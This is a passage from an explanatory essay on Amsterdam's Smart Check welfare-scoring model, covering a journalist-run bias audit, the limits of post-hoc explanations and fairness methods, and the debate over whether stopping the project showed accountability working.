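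An organisation can also mislead the people who check a biased model by giving them explanations that look innocent. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that after-the-fact explanations cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair. Accountability therefore cannot rest on explanations supplied by the party under review. Whoever judges the system needs to test it or see its results.

Amsterdam let outside journalists test its model. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to the city, which ran them on the real data and returned totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind that the organisation knows of. The tests revealed that the model disadvantaged parents. However, the public register still states that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers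 did on almost every sensitive characteristic, although it lists the system as out of use.

The journalists still had to trust the city, which could have sent false totals. They saw no sign that it had, but the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. A regulator with a legal right to inspect the records would be in a stronger position than journalists who depend on a city's goodwill.

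### Whether the principles worked

One interpretation is that the principles worked. The city set conditions in advance, measured the results and stopped after about 1,600 applications, with staff checking every flag. In the childcare scandal, by comparison, the government wrongly accused parents for six years. Groot Wassink had to defend the project before an elected council, and said he would have found it very difficult to justify a biased algorithm there. On this view, organisations should expect some careful projects to fail, and stopping one that does is a success for accountability.

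The other reading is that the principles failed, because years of careful work did not produce a system that the city could show to be fair. De Zwart said that Amsterdam had used every tool recommended by advocates of responsible AI, but on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". Like the Participation Council more than a year before the trial, De Zwart doubted that the city should be scoring welfare applicants at all, a question no bias test could settle. De Zwart suggested using a model to find people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied. Its mistakes would usually result in an unnecessary letter, while a mistake by Smart Check could lead to a home visit.

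The evidence supports the first reading for accountability and the second for debiasing. Public scrutiny and a live trial stopped a system that might have harmed people. Reweighing fixed one gap in an old set of applications but made the city overconfident about new ones. The people most affected also had the least power. The Participation Council could get inputs removed, but it could not make the city justify the project's purpose before spending more on it.

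The standard that ended the project, certainty that the model was unbiased, was also impossible to meet. Çapkurt points out that nobody can rule out bias with certainty, so the question is how much is acceptable and how to reduce it. Weerts makes a similar point in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, adding that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. A city that demands certainty will therefore reject every model, including one that is fairer than its staff.

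Amsterdam did not apply that standard to its staff. When it dropped Smart Check, it went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own test had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, said that returning to this process was also a decision. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.
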